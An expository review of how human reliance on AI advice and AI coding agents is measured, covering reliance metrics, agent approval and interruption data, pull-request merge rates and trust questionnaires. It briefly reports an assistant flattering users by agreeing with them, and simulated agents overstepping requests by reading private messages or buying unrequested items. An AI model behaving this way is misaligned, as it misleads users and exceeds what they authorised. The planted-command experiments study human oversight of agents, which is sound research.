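Dana's RAIR is 24/30, or 0.8, and her RSR is 4/10, or 0.4. She ends with 78 right answers, compared with 60 on her own, 80 for the AI, and 90 for someone who always chose the right answer when either she or the AI had it. Her agreement fraction is 0.90 and her switch fraction is 0.75.

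The advice helped Dana a great deal, yet she would have done slightly better by copying it every time. To beat the AI, she has to save more right answers by holding firm than she loses by holding firm wrongly. With these numbers that means

$$10 \times \text{RSR} > 30 \times (1 - \text{RAIR}), \quad \text{or} \quad \text{RSR} > 3\,(1 - \text{RAIR}).$$

At a RAIR of 0.8, Dana needs an RSR above 0.6. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Dana's reliance does not meet that standard. They add that nobody should expect perfect scores on both measures, because some errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

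RAIR and RSR need to be read together. Someone who always switches to the AI's suggestion has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than those who saw feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. Reporting only one measure would have made the examples look simply good or bad.

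RAIR and RSR can also be expressed in signal detection terms. Among initial disagreements, RAIR is the hit rate and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate. Dana's hit rate of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.6 give a d′ of 0.59, which means she can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' own study could hardly tell right advice from wrong. The researchers asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. The classifier was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. People who saw the advice without an explanation had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. This means they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Their RSR was high because they kept most of their answers whether the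 advice was right or wrong, though Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that people recognised wrong advice.

Berger and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern on a much larger scale. They pooled 10 datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. When people and the AI disagreed, people adopted right advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63, so people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong and a strong tendency to keep their own answers.

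People rejected 80% of the AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected so much of its correct advice that they would have been right more often by always following it. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with them in about 34, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. At the observed rates, people ended up right in roughly 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements, compared with 21 if they had followed the AI every time.

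This reluctance does not extend to all AI advice. Most of the advice in these datasets was a bare verdict or probability from a classifier, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants talked with a chatbot that argued for its advice, and they usually followed it. A study's response bias therefore partly reflects the advisor it used, and the same person may follow a classifier's advice far too rarely but a chatbot's far too often.

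A combined score can hide the difference between bias and sensitivity. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of decisions counted as appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed right advice was not measurably different from their effect on how often people followed wrong advice. When an assistant is usually right, following it more often is enough to raise such a score.

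### Three definitions of the same mistake

Researchers disagree about which of Dana's decisions were over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour and sorted them by which of three views they used. Ten used the traditional view, which considers only whether the advice and the final answer were right. Ten used the appropriateness view, on which RAIR and RSR are based. Two used the dominance view, from work by Cabitza and colleagues, which considers whether the technology's influence improved or damaged the decision.

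| First answer | AI | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
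| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as appropriate reliance in the traditional view and as beneficial over-reliance in the dominance view. In the dominance view, "over-reliance" means only that the person deferred to the technology. A reader who compared the two literatures only by their terms would wrongly conclude that their findings were opposite.

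The case in which everyone is wrong matters more in practice. Dana had ten of them. Under the traditional view each one is over-reliance, even though the AI merely repeated a mistake she had already made. Under the appropriateness view they drop out. Raees and Papangelis's appendix gives a further pair of formulas, which divide both kinds of mistake by the number of initial disagreements. Dana's 100 decisions therefore produce three sets of figures:

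| What the mistakes are divided by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice; all right advice | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Cases where only Dana was right; only the AI | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All initial disagreements | 6 of 40 (15%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |

In the bottom row she looks equally prone to over-reliance and under-reliance, but in the top row she looks about ten times as prone to over-reliance. As with acceptance rates, percentages from different experiments are comparable only if the denominators match.

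There is also no agreed point at which accepting suggestions becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three criteria from earlier research. Reliance may be excessive if the acceptance rate exceeds the system's accuracy. Dana meets this criterion, because she ended up agreeing with the AI 90% of the time and it was right 80% of the time. Reliance may also be excessive if people accept wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones. Carla meets this criterion, but Dana does not, because she accepted 80% of the wrong suggestions and 92.5% of the right ones. The strictest criterion covers only disagreements, and is met if people give up right answers more often than they correct wrong ones. Dana does not meet this one either, because in those cases she gave up 60% of her right answers and corrected 80% of her wrong ones.

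Accuracy remains the most common measure. Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported how often final decisions were right, while 13 reported over-reliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 8 under-reliance. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the other four measures are probably even less common in the wider field.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Dana's results seem contradictory. She did worse than the AI did on its own, which suggests she should have followed it more, but she also gave up six of the ten right answers that the AI disputed, which suggests she followed it too much. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance produces this kind of contradiction because it mixes two problems: how often to follow the AI, and in which cases.

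Their framework, which compares people with an ideal decision-maker, needs four quantities, shown here with Dana's numbers:

- $R_\varnothing$, the baseline, is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Following the AI gives 80.
- $R$, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers case by case. If that information always reveals who is right, it is 90.
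- $B$ is the person's actual score, 78.
- $R^m$ is the best score available to an ideal decision-maker who must switch exactly as often as the person did.

Dana switched in 30 of her 40 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker with 30 switches would use them on the 30 cases where the AI was right, so $R^m$ is also 90. The framework then divides her shortfall in two:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} = \frac{90-90}{10} = 0$$

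$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing} = \frac{90-78}{10} = 1.2$$

Dana followed the AI exactly as often as she should have, but in the wrong cases. Her loss exceeds 1 because she fell below the baseline. Someone who always copied the AI would have the opposite profile, with a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss.

The benchmark depends on what Dana could have known. Suppose she had only her own hunches about when to hold firm. She held firm in ten disagreements, and the AI was right in six of them. An ideal decision-maker with the same hunches would follow the AI every time, because it was more likely to be right even when she doubted it. The benchmark would then fall to 80, and by that standard Dana under-relied on the AI. Her d′ of 0.59 reflected some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but the AI was so much more accurate than she was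 that her doubts were not worth acting on.

Researchers seldom know what information a case contains, so they have to estimate the benchmark. When every case is a different piece of text, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by assuming the ideal decision-maker has hindsight, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases. The upper bound overstates how well the ideal decision-maker could do, so it tends to exaggerate people's discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues use the upper bound in their main analyses but report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

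Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so teaching participants to trust the AI less would have improved their performance by almost nothing.

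Another reanalysis showed that an experiment by Lai and Tan could not have tested what it seemed designed to test. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a classifier that was right 87% of the time, while people alone were right 51% of the time. The benchmark was barely above the baseline because even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so participants had no realistic chance of outperforming the AI.

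Measuring losses in points also gives little weight to trivial mistakes. If Dana and the AI were both guessing, any switch fraction would do equally well, and the framework would record no loss. RAIR and RSR count all mistakes equally, including those on cases where she had no good reason to prefer either answer. However, the framework only covers choices between two existing answers, so it can't assess a person who reads a suggestion and then writes a third answer, as programmers often do.

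### Limits of the experiments

People use an AI's suggestions differently when they have to answer first. In the third reanalysis, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this two-step design. Code editors and chatbots normally show their answer before users give their own, so laboratory results may overstate how well people judge when to rely on AI in everyday use.

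Researchers can avoid this by comparing groups, as Berger and colleagues did for the datasets in which nobody had answered twice. If 60% of people without advice disagree with the AI about a case, and 45% of people with advice do, then the advice reduced disagreement by 15 percentage points out of a possible 60, an acceptance rate of 25%. This method does not disturb people's behaviour, but it cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

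RAIR and RSR can also be based on very few decisions. Schemmer and colleagues' participants judged 16 reviews each, were right about 55% of the time on their own, and received wrong advice on half. On average, each person would have had about four chances to correct their own mistake and four to resist the AI's, so a single decision could move either score by 25 percentage points. Averages over a hundred people are still informative, but an individual's score from such a test is mostly noise. RAIR cannot be calculated for someone who is never wrong when the AI is right.

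Beginners get more questions wrong at first than experts do, including easy ones, where right advice is easier to recognise. Experts are wrong at first only on hard questions, so an expert could have a lower RAIR than a beginner without being worse at taking advice.

Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited people without expertise in the task, mostly online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Someone paid a few cents for each hotel review they judge correctly has less at stake than a doctor and less knowledge to help them catch a mistake. Four of Berger and colleagues' datasets did come from professionals, either dermatologists or doctors performing colonoscopies. In the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare stronger and weaker performers, the two groups did not differ systematically in sensitivity or bias.

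Most of the experiments in the review also measured one-off interactions, so they reveal little about someone who has used the same assistant every day for a year.

### When the answer is not simply right or wrong

All these measures need a known right answer. Factual questions and medical diagnoses usually have one, at least eventually. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisors, points out that personal and moral advice may not. If someone asks whether to leave her job and follows the answer, researchers can't compute a false-alarm rate because they have no right answer to compare it with.

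Even a factual reply from an assistant is rarely a single answer to accept or reject. It may contain accurate facts and a faulty inference, and a reader can use the facts, ignore the inference and ask a follow-up question. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had developed their measures mostly on classification tasks, and that few measures were suited to generative AI.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why reliance is difficult to measure. A user must choose between two options, and the model recommends one with several arguments. If she accepts an argument but picks the other option, it is unclear whether she relied on the model. The model's influence is even harder to locate in a long conversation, because an early reply may shape her later questions.

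They propose replacing the single accept-or-reject decision with several finer measurements. Researchers could compare a user's draft with her final text, separately for sentences and paragraphs, by counting edits or measuring similarity of meaning. They could also record what she adopts at each turn of a conversation and whether she checks anything, for example by clicking on sources. Counting edits is the easiest of these to automate, but like the preserved ratio for code, it cannot show whether the user should have kept the text.

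Two of their other proposals take correctness into account. One is to plant errors in a controlled study and plot how often people rely on an answer against how often answers of that kind are right. This would extend trust calibration to free text, provided researchers can divide the text into claims that are true or false. *Measuring the Human Contribution* scores people in much the same way. It treats each planted error and each true statement in a document as a separate case, and requires people both to catch the errors and to leave the true statements alone. This kind of scoring cannot be used for a judgement about tone, or for a plan that is sensible but not the best.

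Ibrahim and colleagues propose a more radical approach, judging reliance by what happens to the user. They would call reliance appropriate if the user relied on the model and got the outcome she wanted, and over-reliance if she relied on it and did not. Under-reliance would mean that she failed without relying on the model but would have succeeded if she had. For advice about a career or a relationship, researchers might have to wait weeks to learn the outcome.

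These definitions can be applied where no right answer exists, but they make luck part of the measurement. A user who follows excellent advice counts as over-reliant if she fails for unrelated reasons, and one who follows reckless advice counts as relying appropriately if it happens to turn out well. The definition of under-reliance also requires knowing what would have happened if the user had followed the model, which nobody can observe for a single decision. A trial could estimate this across many people by giving the assistant to half of them at random, but it would measure the average effect of access to the assistant, not whether a particular user was right to take its advice.

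## Approving and interrupting AI agents

An AI agent can act as well as answer, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages. People who work with one have to accept or refuse actions as well as text, and some actions leave no trace in the finished work. For example, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can delete data by running a command or expose a password by reading a file, even if the code it delivers looks fine.

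Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow web page. The agent may first present a plan, which she approves or sends back. While working, it may ask for permission before running a command. She can approve that one command, allow all future commands of that kind, or turn on full auto-approval so the agent never asks. She can also interrupt it while it works. At the end, she accepts or rejects the result, which is often a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone can merge into the project.

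Approving an agent's command is much like accepting a suggestion, because the user can read it first. Standing permission covers commands that the agent hasn't written yet, so the user can base it only on general trust in the agent and on how much damage the agent could do. To interrupt the agent, the user has to notice a problem without being prompted. A log with no interruptions doesn't show whether the user was watching.

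### Do experienced users still supervise?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops working.

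Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this interpretation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that repeated approval requests wear down people's attention and that developers judge agents mainly by speed and accuracy and treat oversight as a separate matter.

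Auto-approval may rise with experience partly because people who dislike the agent stop using it. They count in the beginners' figures but not in the experienced users', so the average could rise even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic's curves cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would separate the effect of dropout from a change in habits, but the published curves don't do that. Some of the increase may also have come from people discovering that they could turn off manual approval, which was the default at the time.

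Changes in the work could explain some of the rise in interruptions. People interrupt more on complex tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder ones. The work did change during those months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and reports that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, and that the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%.

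The increases in auto-approval and interruption may come from different people. Suppose 40% of experienced users' turns run on auto-approval, and users interrupt 5% of those turns, the same rate as beginners, but 11.7% of the rest. The average would still be about 9%, even though the people who stopped approving each action had not become more watchful. Anthropic plots auto-approval and interruption separately, so its curves don't rule this out.

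People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Independent data show no similar rise in interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%, but users kept interrupting about 4.5% of turns. They did most of their supervising afterwards, sending a correction, rejection or report of failure after about 46% of turns. The stable interruption rate doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's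 finding, because *SWE-chat* tracked it by date and not by each user's experience.

Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers gives some support to both views. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. However, developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate by checking their actions more closely. In 48 of the 77 comparisons between a kind of work and a type of action, greater autonomy was associated with more approval without close review. Autonomy was not linked to the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons.

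Experienced users evidently still supervise agents, but there is only weak evidence that they do so as effectively as before. An interruption rate has the same limitation as an acceptance rate, since it doesn't show whether people stepped in when the agent was going wrong. Fewer interventions can also be appropriate when the agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

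### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but careful reviewers would also approve most prompts if nearly all requests were harmless.

Suppose a user sees 1,000 approval requests, 10 of them dangerous. If she reads everything, she might reject those 10 and 20 others she doesn't want. If she clicks through almost everything, she might reject one dangerous request and 29 harmless ones. She approves 97% either way. Nobody knows what share of requests are dangerous, but it is probably small. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions taken through its developer interface were irreversible, and users presumably wanted many of those.

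Standing permissions also affect the approval rate because they remove prompts from the count. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some of these rules are broader than they look, since an agent with permission to run any Python program can do almost anything. The approval rate is 97% even though it leaves out many commands that people considered safe and many of the people who review least.

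*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which would be a sensible way to ration attention. In addition, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

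In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Counting anyone who did this for any of the seven types raises the total, but the figures for single types were still substantial, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

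Some approval prompts give even careful readers too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Auto-approval played a part in 80 reports, some of which were also among the 31. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky auto-approval is overall.

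Users reject 39% of plans, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic presents this as evidence of greater scrutiny. But a plan contains many choices, and users may reject the plan just because they prefer another approach, while a command to list files gives them nothing to disagree with. The gap also matches how users divide work with the agent. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

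The planning stage may still be a better time to ask for a decision, because the user can correct a mistaken assumption before the agent acts on it. *Waypoint* (2026), a planning tool built on this idea, shows the agent's assumptions, decisions and criteria for success before the developer authorises the work, then keeps the approved plan for comparison with the result. However, approving a plan doesn't establish whether each later command is safe.

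### Planting a dangerous command

Testing whether people notice bad requests requires planting one, and Anthropic commissioned a large experiment that did this. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

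With so many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger concern, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had no files to lose. Someone paid to complete a task in a disposable environment might approve a command she would refuse on her own computer. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, so the experiment may not exaggerate the problem.

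Anthropic also gives no figure for how often testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3%, like ordinary users, their d′ would be about 0.8. This would suggest that they had some ability to recognise danger but a strong tendency to approve.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits other research in which people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. But it is good evidence of declining vigilance only if the vendor randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, and the vendor didn't explain in its announcement how it chose the timing. If the timing wasn't random, people who clicked quickly might have reached 50 prompts more often, and the group that saw the command late would have contained more careless testers from the start.

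Anthropic published these results to justify making an automated check the default instead of manual approval, so a low score for people helped its case. The experiment is strong evidence that people can miss an obviously dangerous request. The 13.6% figure needs confirmation from researchers who aren't promoting a product before it can be used to estimate how many such requests people miss in their own work.

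An independently funded experiment found much better detection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, a d′ of about 1.8. These figures may understate their judgement, since 30 of 34 people approved one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they welcomed it. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

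Yan's participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers, who had to notice a single bad command among many ordinary ones. Yan's prompts described consequences in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't asked for. The experiments differ in too many respects to tell which of these factors mattered most.

Fatigue does not seem to be the whole explanation, because reducing the number of prompts did not help. Yan had another group set rules in advance to "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the request. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked about such actions, approved 67% of them, compared with 40% among people without rules.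 The reason is unclear. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

### Merging finished work

Researchers can observe acceptance of finished work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by counting how many of an agent's pull requests people merge. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives these figures for 33,596 pull requests:

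| Agent | Merged | Share of its pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 18,004 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,005 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 271 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 2,595 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,139 | 43.0% |
| All | 24,014 | 71.5% |

The overall merge rate mostly reflects Codex, which produced about two-thirds of the pull requests. People merged only 51% of those from the other four agents. The rate also varied by type of work, and across agents people merged 84% of documentation changes but 55% of changes meant to make software faster.

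Merge rates for a single product can vary just as widely. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had generated with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 59.0% in the table. They merged 54.9% of the accepted pull requests without further changes, or about 46% of the total.

Much of the variation comes from where people use agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that configures servers and networks. People merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents whose involvement nobody had disclosed, and 78.9% of those from humans. But within the same project, after adjusting for the size and date of the change, the agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower than the humans'. The agents' higher overall rate therefore came partly from working in projects that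 merge most of what they receive. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which Claude Code's pull requests also did worse than human ones from the same authors and projects.

A project's past decisions on agent pull requests also predict whether it will accept the next one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix slow software. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Among Copilot fixes that people merged or rejected without comment, the merged and rejected fixes had similar descriptions and sizes. As with code completion, a high acceptance rate could mean that a project trusts agents too readily or that it has found work they do well.

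A merge also doesn't show how closely anyone reviewed the change. For the same 33,596 pull requests, *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that the median decision took less than an hour for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot. A quick merge may mean that the change was simple, or that nobody examined it. The same ambiguity applies to Baumann and colleagues' finding that 59.4% of agent-written code survived into developers' commits overall, and 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code. The higher survival rate may not reflect better code, because an automatic scanner found almost four times as many security weaknesses per line in those sessions as in sessions where people wrote all the code themselves.

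### What expertise changes

In Anthropic's expertise study, a model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, which is different from how much they had used agents. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions ended with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

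Experts delegate more and get better results, as we would expect if they can tell what to delegate and recognise when the agent has gone wrong. However, the expertise rating depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A user who happened to catch a mistake would be rated more expert, so some of the link between expertise and recovery may come from how Anthropic measured expertise.

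*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compares core developers of open-source projects with peripheral developers, who contribute less, without relying on a model's rating. Peripheral developers were more likely to merge agents' work without running the automatic checks, while core developers were slightly more active in discussing it.

Knowing about the risks of agents doesn't seem to have the same effect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and approve more actions.

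## What ratings, surveys and feedback reveal

Logs record what people do with an assistant's suggestions but not what they think of them. To learn whether people found an answer useful or patronising, for example, researchers and companies have to ask, using trust questionnaires, ratings of single answers, or thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. But an assistant can also earn better ratings by agreeing with people. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that agreed with users so noticeably that the company withdrew it within days.

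### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". Five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Researchers reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements and average all 12.

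*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scale works for AI. In the first experiment, 270 people in the United States read a short story about a self-driving car, a medical app or an assistant that recommends phone plans. In one version of the phone story, the assistant's last recommendation had poor reception and too little data. In the other, the user had been happy with it. Trust averaged 3.4 when the last recommendation was bad and 5.0 when it was good, so the scale responds to how well a system performs.

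The trust scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system and, together with a few other variables, explained over 70% of the variation in those intentions. This is less impressive than it sounds because the intention questions included "I would follow the system's recommendation", which is close in meaning to "I can trust the system". The same people also answered both within minutes, about a system none of them had used. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, not behaviour.

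Researchers usually give the full 12-question scale at the end of a task, because answering it partway through would interrupt the work. The respondents are therefore people who finished the task, often for pay. This leaves out anyone who tried an assistant at work and gave up on it. A single score at the end also can't show which answers people trusted.

McGrath and colleagues cut the scale to three statements to make it practical to use repeatedly: that the person is confident in the assistant, that it is reliable, and that she can trust it. Although none of the statements mentions honesty, an honest assistant scored 5.3 on the short scale and one that secretly favoured sponsors scored 2.9. But in the story the dishonest assistant also left the user with an overpriced plan, so people may have been reacting to the bad result.

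### Does stated trust predict reliance?

Stated trust is generally a poor guide to behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation that measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average "quite low". They also found that, in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised people's dependence on the automation. A large rise in questionnaire scores may therefore accompany a much smaller change in behaviour.

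In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found that trust scores did not predict how much 17 military aviators used automation. The aviators did several simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was right 70% or 90% of the time. The kind of task and the workload did predict use, and aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to switch the automation on when they were busy. This fits Lee and See's point that circumstances affect whether people act on an attitude, although an experiment with 17 people could easily miss a modest relationship.

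*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, reports a stronger link. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice (correlation 0.425), and trust explained about 18% of the variation. But within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This could happen if distrustful people checked the evidence, found that the AI was right and agreed with it. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

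The overall figure is hard to reconcile with the three group figures, though. Both could be correct only if trust and agreement differed more between the groups than among the people within each group, which would be a remarkable effect for a change of explanation. Until someone resolves this, neither result is good evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a later paper, gives the same correlations but calls the questionnaire scores "subjective reliance" instead of trust, so a reader could easily mistake an attitude for a behaviour.

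Even a perfect correlation between trust and reliance would not show whether people relied on the right suggestions. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected opinions as well as behaviour, most often people's confidence in their decisions. They conclude that these opinions don't necessarily reveal appropriate reliance, partly because people can report high trust in a system simply for agreeing with them.

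### Ratings of single answers

Trust in a particular answer might be more informative than a general attitude. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance, and proposes asking about trust after each decision instead.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 images of skin lesions to each of 418 people in the UK. Each image came with an AI's estimate of the risk of melanoma, a score for how reliable that estimate was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. After each case, participants used three sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. At the end, they completed a 30-item trust questionnaire.

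The final questionnaire barely reflected what people had seen. Each participant got one of five sets of cases, and the AI made more mistakes in some sets than in others. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in the case-by-case trust ratings but only 0.2% in the final questionnaire. Participants' background, mainly their general propensity to trust, explained about 16% of the variation in the questionnaire. A questionnaire at the end of a trial may therefore reflect the respondents more than the assistant.

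The three sliders, meanwhile, gave nearly the same information:

| Ratings compared | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and trustworthiness | 0.93 | 86% |
| Trustworthiness and estimated accuracy | 0.91 | 83% |
| Trust and estimated accuracy | 0.87 | 76% |

Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people may not reliably tell the concepts apart without guidance, and they merged the first two ratings in their analysis. The setting probably contributed, since the sliders appeared together and someone who favours the top of one may favour the top of the next. Participants also had no lesion of their own to worry about, so "trust" could mean little more than believing the prediction was right. A patient deciding whether to skip a biopsy might think a prediction 90% likely to be correct and still not trust it enough to act on it.

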